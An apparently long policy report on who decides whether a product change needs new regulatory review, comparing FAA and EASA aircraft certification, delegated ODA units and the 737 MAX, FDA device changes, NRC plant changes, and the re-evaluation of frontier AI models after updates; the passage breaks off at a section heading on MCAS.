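# Who Classifies a Change: Delegated and Self-Classification in Aviation, Medical Devices, Nuclear Power and Frontier AI

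## What does classifying a change mean, and who can be asked to do it?

Aircraft, nuclear reactors and many medical devices need a regulator's approval before anyone may operate or sell them, and they keep changing afterwards. A supplier stops making a part, a programmer fixes a bug, or a customer wants a larger display. Nobody could review the whole product again after every change, but if no changes were reviewed, the approval would soon describe a product that no longer exists. Regulators therefore let some changes go ahead and require a new review before others. Change classification is the decision about which of these two groups a change belongs to. Companies that train artificial intelligence face a similar decision, because they test a model for dangerous abilities before release and then keep changing it.

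### Where the line lies, and who applies it

Classifying a change involves two questions that people often confuse: where the line between small and large changes lies, and who decides which side a change falls on. In US aviation, separate documents cover the two questions. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the US government's online text of federal regulations (eCFR), draws the line by defining a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or other characteristics that bear on airworthiness. In another document, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states that the company holding the approved design must work out whether its own change is major or minor.

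Different parties can also decide which side of the same line a change falls on. In the European Union, every change to an aircraft design is either major or minor. The aviation safety agency, EASA, lets a design firm classify its own changes if the firm's approval includes that privilege. EASA's guidance also describes a procedure in which the firm proposes a classification and the agency approves it.

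It matters who classifies a change because regulators mostly draw the line between classes in words, which leave more room for judgment than a numerical limit such as a weight in kilograms. In the United States, most medium-risk medical devices reach the market through a notification called a 510(k), which the maker sends to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker must file a new one for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The agency concedes in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret words like "major" and "significant" differently.

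Nuclear power's criteria for classifying changes are also hard to interpret. *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016), a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Office of the Inspector General of how the agency oversees plant changes, describes an inspector with more than ten years' experience who went back to the original rulemaking papers to find out what a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood of an accident meant. When criteria are this unclear, two honest people can disagree about how to classify the same change, so whoever makes the decision has real power over the outcome.

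### One update, four deciders

A hypothetical company makes a bedside monitor that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and sounds an alarm when the level falls too low. Nurses complain that the alarm goes off whenever a patient rolls over, so a programmer changes the software to average its readings over twelve seconds instead of six. There are fewer false alarms, but a real fall in oxygen now takes a few seconds longer to set off the alarm.

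The company considers this change a noise filter, and the new code is five lines long. But FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) lists response times among the specifications that can influence how well a device performs clinically, and a software change that could significantly affect such a specification probably needs a new 510(k). Someone must therefore decide whether a few seconds are significant. Without changing the test, the law can give that decision to the regulator, to a delegate who acts for the regulator, to an outside body that the company pays, or to the company itself, which then keeps a record that an inspector may ask to see.

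If the regulator decides, the company sends the agency a description of the update, perhaps with its own view of how large the change is. An official reads it and can ask for test data, call the change large and order a full review, or let it through. Hospitals keep using the old software until she decides. However, she sees only what the company sends. FDA counts what programmers call bug fixes, hot fixes, patches and tweaks as design changes, but a company that doesn't think of its filter as a change won't send it to anyone.

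Delegation means that private persons or firms make findings on the regulator's behalf. They may work for the very company whose product they examine. The FAA's *Delegation and Designee Background* describes people who are paid by aircraft manufacturers but act as the agency's surrogates. For the monitor, the delegate might be an engineer in the same office as the programmer. He can see the update early, perhaps while the programmer is still writing it, and it cannot be released until he signs. The agency may never see this particular update, but it supervises the engineer. The FAA, for one, accepts that it remains responsible for overseeing and managing its delegates.

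An outside body is further removed from the programmer, but the company usually still pays it. McAllister's *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (2012) describes schemes in which a firm must hire an accredited private verifier to judge its compliance with the rules, while the government keeps the power to oversee and punish. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, finds such schemes in imported food, children's products and medical devices. Its *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* notes that the regulated firms generally choose to contract with the assessor and pay it themselves.

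The monitor company would send its update to the assessor it has hired. Whether the assessor can stop the update depends on when the rules require its review. If the company needs a certificate before release, the assessor can block the software by withholding the certificate. In the European carbon market, by contrast, McAllister describes verifiers who check a company's emissions report once a year, after the emissions have happened. Under a similar yearly check, the assessor would review the monitor's new alarm only after it was in use at the bedside.

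In self-classification, the firm that makes a change classifies it on its own behalf. Someone in the company's regulatory department works through the FDA's questions, concludes that delaying the alarm by a few seconds is not significant, and files a page explaining why. The software goes out that week without anyone outside the company having reviewed the decision. An investigator may ask for the file a year later, or never. If she disagrees with the decision, the FDA can act against further sales, because a company may not sell a device that needs a new 510(k) until the agency clears it. But that action cannot protect patients who were already monitored with the slower alarm.

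Real systems mix these arrangements, partly because classifying a change and approving it are separate acts. EASA treats them as two privileges, one to classify changes and another to approve the minor ones. Since 2019 an approved European design firm may also certify some major changes itself, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019). In other hybrids, the firm classifies the easy cases and takes the hard ones to the regulator. EASA, for example, wants firms to consult it wherever the classification is in doubt, though this does little when a firm has no doubts.

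### Why regulators leave the decision to firms

The most obvious reason to let owners classify their own changes is the number of changes. In 2015, NRC staff estimated that the owner of each US reactor carried out about 475 initial screenings a year to check whether a change could adversely affect the functions of the plant's equipment. About five of those led to a fuller written evaluation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General puts the national total at about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. An agency that read every one would spend nearly all its time on changes that owners had decided needed no further evaluation, though these figures don't show how many of those decisions were right.

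Another reason is that the programmer who wrote the filter understands it better than any official would after an afternoon of reading. The FAA recruits its delegates from private industry because they already know the technology and the rules. It also says it lacks the resources to do all the certification work itself.

Delay also costs money and can sometimes reduce safety. According to the FAA, each time it expanded its delegation programme, it promised in the official notice that the public would get faster service than the agency could provide. In one notice, it added that safety would improve because delegates would take over routine tasks, freeing staff to work on other areas that affect safety. The European Commission gave reducing administrative burden as a reason for its 2019 change. The agencies made these statements to explain rules they were adopting, and none of the statements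 measures what happened to safety afterwards. The argument is still reasonable, and it has some support because changes that skip new review remain subject to other controls. A US device maker, for example, must still test its altered design and document the change under the FDA's quality rules, which have followed an international standard since February 2026.

None of this removes the conflict of interest. If the monitor company classifies its update as large, it has to pay for a submission and wait for the answer, and a competitor may ship first, whereas if it classifies the update as small, it can ship this week. This incentive can affect the classification even if nobody lies. The rule requires a prediction about whether a few seconds could make a significant difference, and a manager whose colleagues are waiting for the release will find it easier to believe that they couldn't. The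 company knows the most about the change because it made it, but it made it in order to sell it, so a regulator who relies on the company's knowledge also relies on a judgment shaped by its commercial interest.

A delegate employed by the firm or an assessor it hires faces a weaker form of the same temptation. McAllister points to financial auditors, whose lack of independence from the companies that hired them contributed to the collapse of the energy company Enron. How well an inspector can counter the temptation depends on how many files she reads and what happens to a firm caught misclassifying a change. The volume of changes is therefore a good reason to let firms classify the trivial ones themselves, but a much weaker reason to let them leave borderline ones unreported.

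### Two ways of getting it wrong

Under-classification means treating a change as smaller than the rule requires, so that it escapes review. If the change is unsafe, users are harmed. For example, an alarm might sound late when a patient's oxygen falls, and no one outside the company would have checked whether the delay was safe. The error is also hard for outsiders to detect, because the only record of the change is in the firm's own files.

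Small changes can also add up. Suppose the company had stretched the averaging from six seconds to eight, then ten, then twelve, and compared each release only with the one before. Each change would look trivial. The FDA therefore has makers compare the changed device with the version it last cleared, so that the combined change can cross the threshold even if no single step does.

The opposite mistake, over-classification, is treating a change as larger than the rule requires. The firm loses time and money, and officials spend hours on a harmless update that they could have spent on a dangerous one. Users also wait longer for improvements. If the slower alarm is safe, nurses keep running to false alarms during the review. The harm from delaying security patches is obvious enough that the FDA expects no new 510(k) in many cases where a change only strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing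 else in the device.

Firms notice over-classification at once and can complain about it. The law firm Sidley (2017) recounts that after the FDA proposed new guidance on device changes in 2011, manufacturers claimed it would sharply increase the number of submissions, and Congress withdrew the draft by legislation the following year. A patient harmed by an under-classified update will rarely know that the update was classified at all. Regulators therefore probably face pressure mostly against over-classification, whichever error is more common.

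### The same decision for an AI model

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training the program on examples. A version is one fixed state of the model. Product names don't reliably identify versions, because a developer can change the model and keep the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists ten documented releases in nineteen months under the name deepseek-chat, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to offer its model to programmers.

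Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of examples. It changes the weights, so it produces a new version. A company can also change what users encounter without changing the weights. It can rewrite the standing instructions the model receives with every request, connect the model to a new tool such as a web browser, or replace the filter that blocks dangerous questions. The term "model update" covers both kinds of change.

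Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run capability evaluations before a major release. These evaluations test what a model can do, and the most relevant ones here test whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The developer reports the results in a system card, a public document that describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. The card describes the model that was tested, so after an update somebody has to decide whether it still describes the model being sold or whether the tests need repeating, which is called re-evaluation.

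An outsider can't easily check the answer. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models to programmers and found that none made enough information public for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. One rater scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The result therefore covers only what outsiders can see, and the companies may keep better records internally.

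Both kinds of error can also occur with AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in government agencies, argues that a full public process for every minor adjustment would halt deployment, yet an update that shifts how often an agency grants disability benefits can amount to a new rule. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, find a similar dilemma for the people who use such systems. Notifying them of every change would overwhelm them with trivial information, but telling them nothing would leave them trusting a system that no longer behaves as they have learned to expect.

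Re-evaluation can be partial, however. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update reopens only those parts of an evaluation whose objects, conditions or assumptions it changes. The definitions of the test tasks and the scoring rules can often stay, while claims about the model's outputs need fresh evidence once the tested build has changed materially. This approach would reduce the extra testing that over-classification causes, since a cautious developer could repeat a few tests instead of hundreds. The developer would still have to judge which parts the update affects, and "materially" is as open to argument as "significantly" is for the maker of the monitor.

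## How does aviation law sort design changes?

In the United States, the FAA approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. Each certificate has a certification basis, which lists the rules the design must meet and the dated version of each. When a manufacturer changes an old design, someone must decide how much evidence the FAA sees. Because the FAA keeps amending its safety rules, someone must also decide whether the changed design must meet today's rules or may keep those of decades ago. US law settles both questions through a series of tests, and different parties decide different tests.

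### Minor or major

Under the first test, in section 21.93 of the federal aviation regulations, a change with no appreciable effect on airworthiness is minor, and every other change is major. The regulations also class a voluntary change that may make certain kinds of aircraft louder as an "acoustical change", even if it is otherwise minor.

Whether a change is minor or major determines when the FAA sees evidence. Section 21.95 allows a minor change to be approved, by any method the FAA accepts, before the firm sends the agency any data. For a major change, section 21.97 requires the applicant to supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the applicable rules, explain how it showed this, and certify that it has complied.

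Section 21.93 does not specify who applies the test. It states only that changes "are classified as minor and major". When the FAA drafted guidance on the distinction in 2009, MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement aircraft parts, objected. Its *New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major / Minor Changes in Type Design* argues that the regulation requires nobody to classify a change, and that the draft created a duty to do so while claiming it already existed. MARPA saw no point in a formal analysis to prove that a replacement part is harmless when a supplier makes it under licence from the original manufacturer. It added that the new draft still left "appreciable" undefined, although an earlier advisory committee had admitted that the regulation gives the public no objective standard.

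The association has a point about the wording, but a firm can't know that it is entitled to the minor route without asking whether its change is minor. Because the FAA need not receive the data first, the firm will usually be the one to classify the change, as the FAA maintains.

### Substantial, significant or neither

A major change faces two more tests. The FAA sets out the procedure in *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), an advisory circular, which is guidance that firms need not follow. The firm first checks that its change is not "substantial". Under section 21.19, a change is substantial if the FAA finds it "so extensive that a substantially complete investigation of compliance" is necessary, meaning that engineers would have to recheck nearly the whole aircraft. If so, the firm must apply for a new type certificate, and the whole aircraft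 must meet current rules.

If the change is not substantial, the firm can amend the existing certificate, and section 21.101 determines which rules apply. The industry calls the two sections together the changed product rule. By default, the change and every area it affects must meet the rules in force on the day the firm applies. But if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", the firm may use earlier versions of the rules, though generally none older than those already in its certificate.

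Section 21.101 makes a change automatically significant in two cases:

- The aircraft does not retain its general configuration or its principles of construction.
- The assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

According to FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written by an advisory committee drawn mostly from industry, the circular's tables of examples treat a reduction in the number of flight crew as significant. This is presumably because designers of a two-pilot cockpit assume that two pilots will operate it.

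When neither criterion applies, the FAA has to use its judgment. It must consider the change together with all previous relevant design changes and all related revisions to the rules in the certificate, so a firm can't avoid the test by dividing a large redesign into small ones.

A significant change does not have to meet every current rule. Areas the change does not affect can stay under the older rules. An affected area can too, if the FAA finds that meeting the newer rule would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical. If a design feature is so novel that the current rules don't cover it properly, the firm must meet special conditions written for that feature.

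Under the regulations, the FAA decides whether a change is "substantial" and whether it is "significant", but it starts from the firm's proposal. In the procedure the FAA describes, a firm that wants to use older rules makes a preliminary classification and proposes a certification basis. The firm also sorts its changes into related and unrelated groups, and the significance test applies to each group. The FAA then determines whether the classification and the proposed certification basis are consistent with the rules.

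Minor changes never reach this stage because they automatically count as not significant under the circular. The firm's own decision at the first test can therefore keep a change from reaching the later tests, where the law gives the decision to the FAA. A firm that wrongly calls a change minor avoids both sending data in advance and meeting the newest rules.

### From piston to turbine

Suppose a company holds a type certificate from the 1970s for a nine-passenger aircraft with two piston engines, and wants to replace them with turbine engines. The new engines would change the aircraft's weight and how it flies, so the change is major. Section 21.101 sets less strict requirements for very light aircraft and some slow ones, but this aircraft is too large to qualify for them.

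The circular's tables list a switch from piston to turbine engines as significant but not substantial, so the company can keep its 1970s certificate and apply to amend it. The engine mounts, fuel system and engine instruments will have to meet today's rules because the change affects them. The cabin seats can probably stay under the 1970s rules. If meeting one of today's fuel-system rules would mean redesigning the wing for very little gain in safety, the company can ask the FAA for an exception.

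If the company had moved the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom, the tables would point to a substantial change and a new certificate. The company would probably have classified fitting a slightly lighter reading lamp as a minor change, and the FAA might not have seen any data beforehand.

### Why the newest rules became the default

Until the early 1940s, a firm that wanted to fit a different engine to an aircraft had to apply for a new certificate and meet current standards. This was a small burden, because the standards hardly changed from one year to the next. As technology and standards began to change faster, the FAA's predecessor required a new certificate only for quite extensive changes.

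FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), the rule that reversed the default, explains that by the end of the twentieth century manufacturers were launching fewer completely new designs and keeping old ones in production for decades. Each new model differed little from the one before, but the latest could differ greatly from the first. A firm could choose between the rules in its certificate and the current ones, and the agency had no authority to require newer rules just to make a product safer. The 2000 rule applied to large transport aircraft from December 2001 and to other products from December 2002. It also covers supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to a certified product, because the FAA did not want firms to avoid newer rules by choosing a different kind of application.

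The FAA argued that redesigning unaffected parts could reduce safety by introducing unforeseen problems, and that it made little sense to alter a well-understood design with a good service record just to meet a new standard. The exceptions therefore have both a safety argument and a financial one behind them, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which persuaded the agency in a given case.

### The 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 design

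The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in December 1967 and approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth model derived from it, in March 2017. The fullest account of the MAX's approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after two MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but its rival Airbus was already selling a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. An industry analyst estimated at the time that a new design would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing chose new engines, and in January 2012 it applied to amend the 737's existing certificate.

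That June, Boeing sent the FAA a paper listing 201 "significant changes" from the previous model: 56 to the airframe, 94 to systems, 36 to propulsion and 15 to payload. One of the software changes was MCAS, a flight-control function that later played a critical role in both MAX crashes. In July 2012, the FAA found that the aircraft was "a significant product level change". The MAX therefore had to meet the rules in force when Boeing applied, unless an exception applied. Seven years later, after the crashes, an FAA web page described the design as having had "minor changes", which is hard to reconcile with the agency's own finding.

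So the FAA did not under-classify the MAX on the significance test. Boeing used exceptions to stay under some older rules, and the House staff document one, for crew alerting, in detail. The current rule requires warnings to reach pilots through at least two senses and requires the system to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. According to a Boeing presentation from June 2012, the 737's existing alerts would not comply. A compliant design would need an integrated display that shows faults and helps pilots prioritize them, as on the 787. In the presentation, Boeing warned of considerable cost, schedule risk and a significant effect on pilot training.

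Boeing planned to argue that compliance was "impractical" because the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety. The presentation proposed asking the finance staff how to structure the "cost story" and sought support from the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In February 2014, the FAA noted that a major reason Boeing had given was to keep the cockpit similar to those of other 737s. The FAA eventually accepted that the new system was impractical and too expensive, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which relies on *Seattle Times* reporting for this last step.

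Some experts told the newspaper that the newer system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two accidents, though nobody can establish that now. The exception shows that a firm can lose the argument about classification and still keep an old rule if it persuades the regulator that the new one costs too much.

People who have studied the case disagree about whether a new type certificate would have helped. A special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, and each said a new certificate would have brought neither closer scrutiny nor a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let the company leave out modern safety features. They disagree partly because FAA engineers may well examine an amendment as closely as a new design, but against different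 rules. An applicant for a new certificate can't use the impracticality exception in section 21.101, although it can ask the FAA to accept other features that provide equivalent safety.

A joint review by the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions criticised the process rather than the choice of certificate. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It also found that the rule worked for individual changes, but that the process did not adequately address cumulative effects, how new and existing systems interact, or how pilots respond.

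### Proposals to redraw the lines

In December 2020, Congress ordered the FAA to review the rule. CAEP's *Changed Product Rule Information* (2024), a paper the United States presented to an international committee on aviation and the environment, lists the options the agency had to consider. One was to bar amendments to type certificates over a certain age. A limit of forty years, for example, would have ruled out certifying the MAX by amending its 1967 certificate. Another was to bar amendments involving certain features, such as a new flight control system.

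Another act, passed in May 2024, gave the FAA eighteen months to propose a revision of section 21.101 and three years to complete it. For significant changes, the revised rule must require the FAA to notify the public and allow comments before it approves an exception for impracticality. Under such a rule, outsiders could have disputed Boeing's case on crew alerting before the FAA accepted it.

The FAA had meanwhile set up the advisory committee whose 2024 report describes the circular's tables. Under the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), the agency selects the members, the meetings are closed to the public, and the committee can only advise. Industry members did most of the work on the committee's fourteen recommendations of December 2024, and foreign regulators took part as observers.

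Much of that first report is about when a change is substantial. The committee found that poor guidance had led to inconsistent decisions, and that people sometimes failed to consider section 21.19 at all. It proposed counting how many of five characteristics a change affects: the aircraft's main physical configuration, its airframe dimensions, its systems, its means of propulsion, and its thrust or weight. A change to a large transport aircraft would be substantial if it affected at least three. Each numerical characteristic has a threshold, such as a change of more than 40 per cent in fuselage length, 30 per cent in exposed wing area, or 45 per cent in thrust or maximum take-off weight.

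The committee's argument against relying on a single number is persuasive. The FAA committee reported that the weight or thrust of one Cessna jet had grown by up to 87 per cent since its first certificate without requiring engineers to recheck nearly the whole aircraft. The foreign regulators had themselves written that the extent of the redesign should count for more than any percentage. A threshold of three changed characteristics would also be more predictable than the words "so extensive". But it would be generous to manufacturers in some cases, since an airliner with 60 per cent more thrust and no other listed change would fall short of the threshold, with only one characteristic affected. Most of the people who proposed the thresholds work for companies that would have to pay for the new certificates.

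The committee and the regulators also disagreed about which earlier version a change should be compared with. The regulators wanted to judge whether a change is substantial against a fixed "reference type design", which a firm could replace with a later design only by showing that the whole aircraft met current rules without exceptions. Small changes would then add up, as they do when the FDA compares a medical device with the version it last cleared. The committee generally opposed using any reference other than the version being altered. It drafted its recommendations on the assumption that the regulators' approach would be adopted, but asked that firms be allowed to replace the reference even with some exceptions, arguing that this would encourage them to update their designs more often.

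The regulators' sharpest criticism was of the 2024 report's definition of a "product level change", the category that would contain all significant and substantial changes. The report defined it as a change affecting an aircraft's "key operational and design characteristics". In August 2025, the regulators replied that this was complex and imprecise. They feared it would make decisions more subjective and could lower the number of changes found significant, partly because the word "and" seemed to require a change to affect both kinds of characteristic. FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (8 July 2026) says the committee had not intended this. The addendum substitutes a shorter definition that covers any change affecting the product's key characteristics.

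Another proposal in the addendum could matter more. The committee wants the FAA to stop considering later amendments to the rules when it decides whether a change is significant, though earlier design changes would still count. For example, if a firm makes a modest alteration to an old cockpit warning system, and the rules for such systems have become much stricter since the original certificate, the FAA can currently call the alteration significant because of that gap. Under the proposal, it would consider only how much the design had changed.

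This would make the test simpler and let a firm predict the result without studying decades of rule changes. However, it would remove a consideration that probably tends to make changes count as significant, especially for the oldest designs. The regulators' recorded concern about fewer significant findings related to the definition, but it seems to apply at least as much here.

The FAA does not appear to have acted on any of this yet. Broderick reported in the trade press article *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025. Congress's deadline for a proposal passed that November, and the committee was still submitting advice eight months later. In June 2026 the FAA did propose other changes, in *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026). These would amend various airworthiness standards for large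 aircraft and their engines, and the agency expects them to make new and changed products cheaper to certify. But on 17 August 2026 the eCFR text of section 21.101 still required the FAA to consider rule revisions when judging whether a change is significant, and allowed exceptions for impracticality without public comment.

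## How do company employees come to act for the aviation regulator?

When a manufacturer makes a major change, it must show that the altered design meets the rules, and the person who checks that evidence for the FAA often works for the manufacturer. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), one aircraft manufacturer approved about 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

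Company employees can act for the FAA because section 44702(d) of title 49 of the US Code lets the agency delegate matters related to issuing certificates, including the necessary tests and inspections, to a qualified private person. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for Congress, explains that the FAA may withdraw a delegation at any time for any appropriate reason. Anyone affected by a delegate's decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it. The FAA can also reopen a decision on its own initiative, and may change or reverse it if it finds it unreasonable or unwarranted. These powers only help if somebody notices a doubtful decision.

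### From appointed engineers to authorised companies

Private individuals were already helping the government examine and test aircraft in the 1920s. In the 1940s, the FAA's predecessor began to appoint designated engineering representatives, who could give certain approvals on its behalf. Many worked for aircraft or engine manufacturers, and others for airline maintenance facilities and repair stations. A manufacturer's stress engineer, for example, might approve a colleague's calculations for a new wing bracket. Elias reports that the FAA considers such people legally distinct from their employers while they perform a delegated function.

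From 1956 the government also delegated certification functions to whole organisations, beginning with approved manufacturers. A programme in the 1960s let the engineering staff of approved repair stations issue supplemental type certificates. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) says this programme was meant to reduce delays. That rule created a single programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and by November 2009 the FAA had moved all its delegated organisations into it.

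Both forms still exist. Under the older one, the FAA appoints an individual. Under ODA, it authorises an organisation (the ODA holder), and a group of at least two people within it (the ODA unit) makes the findings. eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) requires each holder to have a procedures manual approved by the FAA. The manual sets out what the unit may do, how it must do it, and how the company appoints, trains and audits the unit's members. The holder must give members enough authority to do their work and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. The FAA may inspect the holder's records and facilities at any time and for any reason.

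An ODA therefore shifts much of the FAA's supervisory work to the company, which selects the unit's members and reviews their work while the FAA supervises the company. The FAA keeps some control over who joins. Its 2013 procedures required FAA staff to review a holder's selections for at least two years. The FAA's *Crosswalk*, a guide to later policy, lists a 2021 memorandum on FAA approval of members chosen by holders that work on type certification.

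The FAA grants an ODA only if the company generates enough certification work and the agency will benefit and has the staff to manage the arrangement. A company that wants to make findings about its own type designs must already have earned a type certificate through the standard process. Thirteen manufacturers had this authority in March 2021.

### A new engine, from plan to certificate

Suppose the company replacing piston engines with turbines on its nine-passenger aircraft has such an ODA. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2018) sets out what would have happened next before March 2026, when the FAA replaced it with the 2025 edition.

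The company drafted a certification plan, which the head of its ODA unit sent to the FAA team that oversaw the company. The submission had a covering document called a program notification letter. It also included a formal application, a plan for checking that test parts matched the drawings, and a list of the areas in which the company thought the FAA should take part. Unit members generally could not begin their delegated work on the project until the FAA team had agreed in writing.

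The FAA then decided how much of the work to keep. It could not delegate interpreting the airworthiness standards, or accepting a different design feature as equally safe when the aircraft did not meet a rule directly. It also set the certification basis and identified where the design needed special conditions. The head of the company's ODA unit usually chaired the meetings where this happened, but the FAA made the decisions.

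The agency could also keep work that it was free to delegate if the company had performed badly, if a feature was new to the company, or if the aircraft's safety depended heavily on a particular part. For the turbine conversion, the FAA might have kept the work on the fuel system and left the engine instruments to the unit. It had to give the company its reasons for taking part. If FAA staff wanted to watch a test only as part of their supervision and could not attend, the company could go ahead without them.

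After that, company employees did two jobs. Project engineers had to show compliance, for instance by calculating the loads on the new engine mounts. Unit members had to find compliance, which meant approving the test plans, watching tests and deciding whether the results satisfied the rule. From 2016, the FAA could let a company skip the second job for some low-risk items and have the unit rely on what the project engineers had shown, provided the company had a record of getting similar data approved and used the same method as before.

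The company certified that it had met the requirements, and the unit signed a statement of completion. The FAA then issued the amended type certificate, because no ODA holder could do so. By then the agency had seen the plan and whatever else it had chosen to examine, but it might not have looked at most of the calculations.

### Who decides that a change is minor?

The FAA would have heard about the turbine conversion in any case, because every amendment to a type certificate required a notification letter. Other design changes required a letter only if they were major and the company's approved manual did not exempt that kind of change. Someone at the company therefore had to classify such a change before the FAA heard about it, as the agency expects.

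The FAA had to agree in writing before the unit worked on a project that needed a letter, but these steps did not require its agreement when a company classified a change as minor. Instead, the FAA approved the company's procedure in advance. Genesys Aerosystems' *ODA Manual* (2023), for example, is more than 400 pages long and has an appendix on determining whether a change is major or minor. The FAA must approve an ODA holder's manual before granting the authorisation, so it can object to a poor method of classification, but it is much harder for it to object when a company applies a good method badly.

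The FAA could find out afterwards, because every quarter the company had to send it a list of the design changes the company's unit had approved without a notification letter. If the company had classified a new reading lamp as a minor change and the unit had approved it, the lamp would have appeared on that list up to three months later. An FAA engineer who spotted a misclassified change could ask for the file, but aircraft might already be flying with the new part.

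The FAA paid a little more attention to major changes that needed no letter. The company normally still had to notify the FAA office responsible for that class of aircraft, unless the office had agreed to waive notice for that type of project. In 2017, however, the FAA stopped requiring its standards staff to determine whether ODA projects exempt from the letter were "significant", the test that decides whether newer rules apply. In July 2025 the FAA still listed the 2017 policy as applicable, along with a 2023 policy that narrows companies' discretion by classing as major any change that would materially alter safety-critical information.

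An ODA combines delegation with self-classification. Unit members act for the FAA when they find that a major change complies, but a company that classifies a change as minor is mostly acting for itself, even if the same people do both. The unit can catch a major change misclassified as minor only if one of its members questions the classification.

In Europe, a design firm may classify its own changes only if EASA has granted it that privilege, whereas an American manufacturer classifies its own changes whether or not it has an ODA. The European approach lets the agency trust a firm to design aircraft without also trusting it to decide which changes the agency sees. But once a firm has the privilege, the European system has the same weakness as the American one, because the regulator depends on the firm to recognise a difficult case.

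### The case for delegation, and who watches the delegates

The FAA could not do all this work with its present staff. In 2015 it had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers. By 2021 its whole certification service employed about 1,350 people, fewer than one per manufacturer. The agency told the inspector general that without ODA, aircraft production and repair would be "unacceptably delayed".

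Delegation also draws on company engineers' expertise, and the FAA argues that it frees agency staff for riskier work. The FAA also says that managing organisations, as it does under ODA, is more efficient than managing many individual designees, in a passage of the new procedures quoted in NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025).

I find the staffing argument hard to dispute, but it depends on the FAA moving its staff to the riskiest work. Employee unions doubted that the FAA had the resources to oversee a larger programme.

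The inspector general's 2015 audit tested that assumption. The auditors visited six ODA companies, five of them chosen at random from 46 manufacturers, and the six FAA offices that oversaw them.

The FAA could not tell how many people it needed to oversee ODAs. Its staffing model used the average time spent overseeing an ODA, regardless of the company's size, and left out the office of about 40 people that oversaw Boeing. Team leaders at four of the six offices worried about staffing and a backlog of projects awaiting approval. One manager who asked for more staff was told to borrow some from another office, and it took about six months to reach an initial agreement.

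The FAA also did not direct the staff it had towards the greatest risks. Each team worked through an 18-item checklist every year and audited the company every two years. About half of the 123 problems these audits found at five companies were minor, such as paperwork errors. In one case, the FAA and a company took more than a year to resolve an issue with informal notes left in a project folder. Meanwhile, 70 of the 159 engineers and inspectors on the six teams did not complete the minimum number of inspections in 2014, partly because the teams understood the requirement differently from headquarters.

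The samples were also small. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 company employees who did manufacturing work on the FAA's behalf, and reviewed the work of nine. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's statistician said an appropriate sample would be almost 60. Another 411 such employees worked at suppliers' sites, 101 of them abroad. The FAA reviewed 16 of the 411, all in the United States and all from one company. Four companies' own audits had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, but FAA offices differed in how they used the audit reports.

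The auditors examined supervision and did not recheck the companies' technical decisions, so their figures don't measure how often a unit member approved a bad design or a company misclassified a change. The sampling figures also mainly concern manufacturing. Still, they suggest that the FAA's routine checks were unlikely to catch such errors.

The FAA accepted six of the nine recommendations and partly accepted the other three. It issued guidance on sampling and on companies' self-audits in August 2016. It also promised to revise its ODA procedures by March 2017 to provide risk-based tools, but did not issue the edition that makes this change until October 2025.

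The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that the new procedures replace the two-yearly audit and the annual record with checks spread through the year. The FAA sets a surveillance period of one to four years for each company, based on its performance and the complexity of its authorisation. It decides how many checks each delegated function needs by multiplying the severity of a possible failure by its likelihood, which it estimates from the number of corrective actions the company has yet to complete. A company with few known problems will therefore tend to get fewer checks, even if few are known because the FAA has rarely checked it.

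## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about delegated judgement, and what has changed since?

The inspector general's 2015 audit did not establish whether the delegates did their work well. Investigators have since read the emails about one piece of software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 and had two crashes in its first two years.

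### Why the aircraft had MCAS

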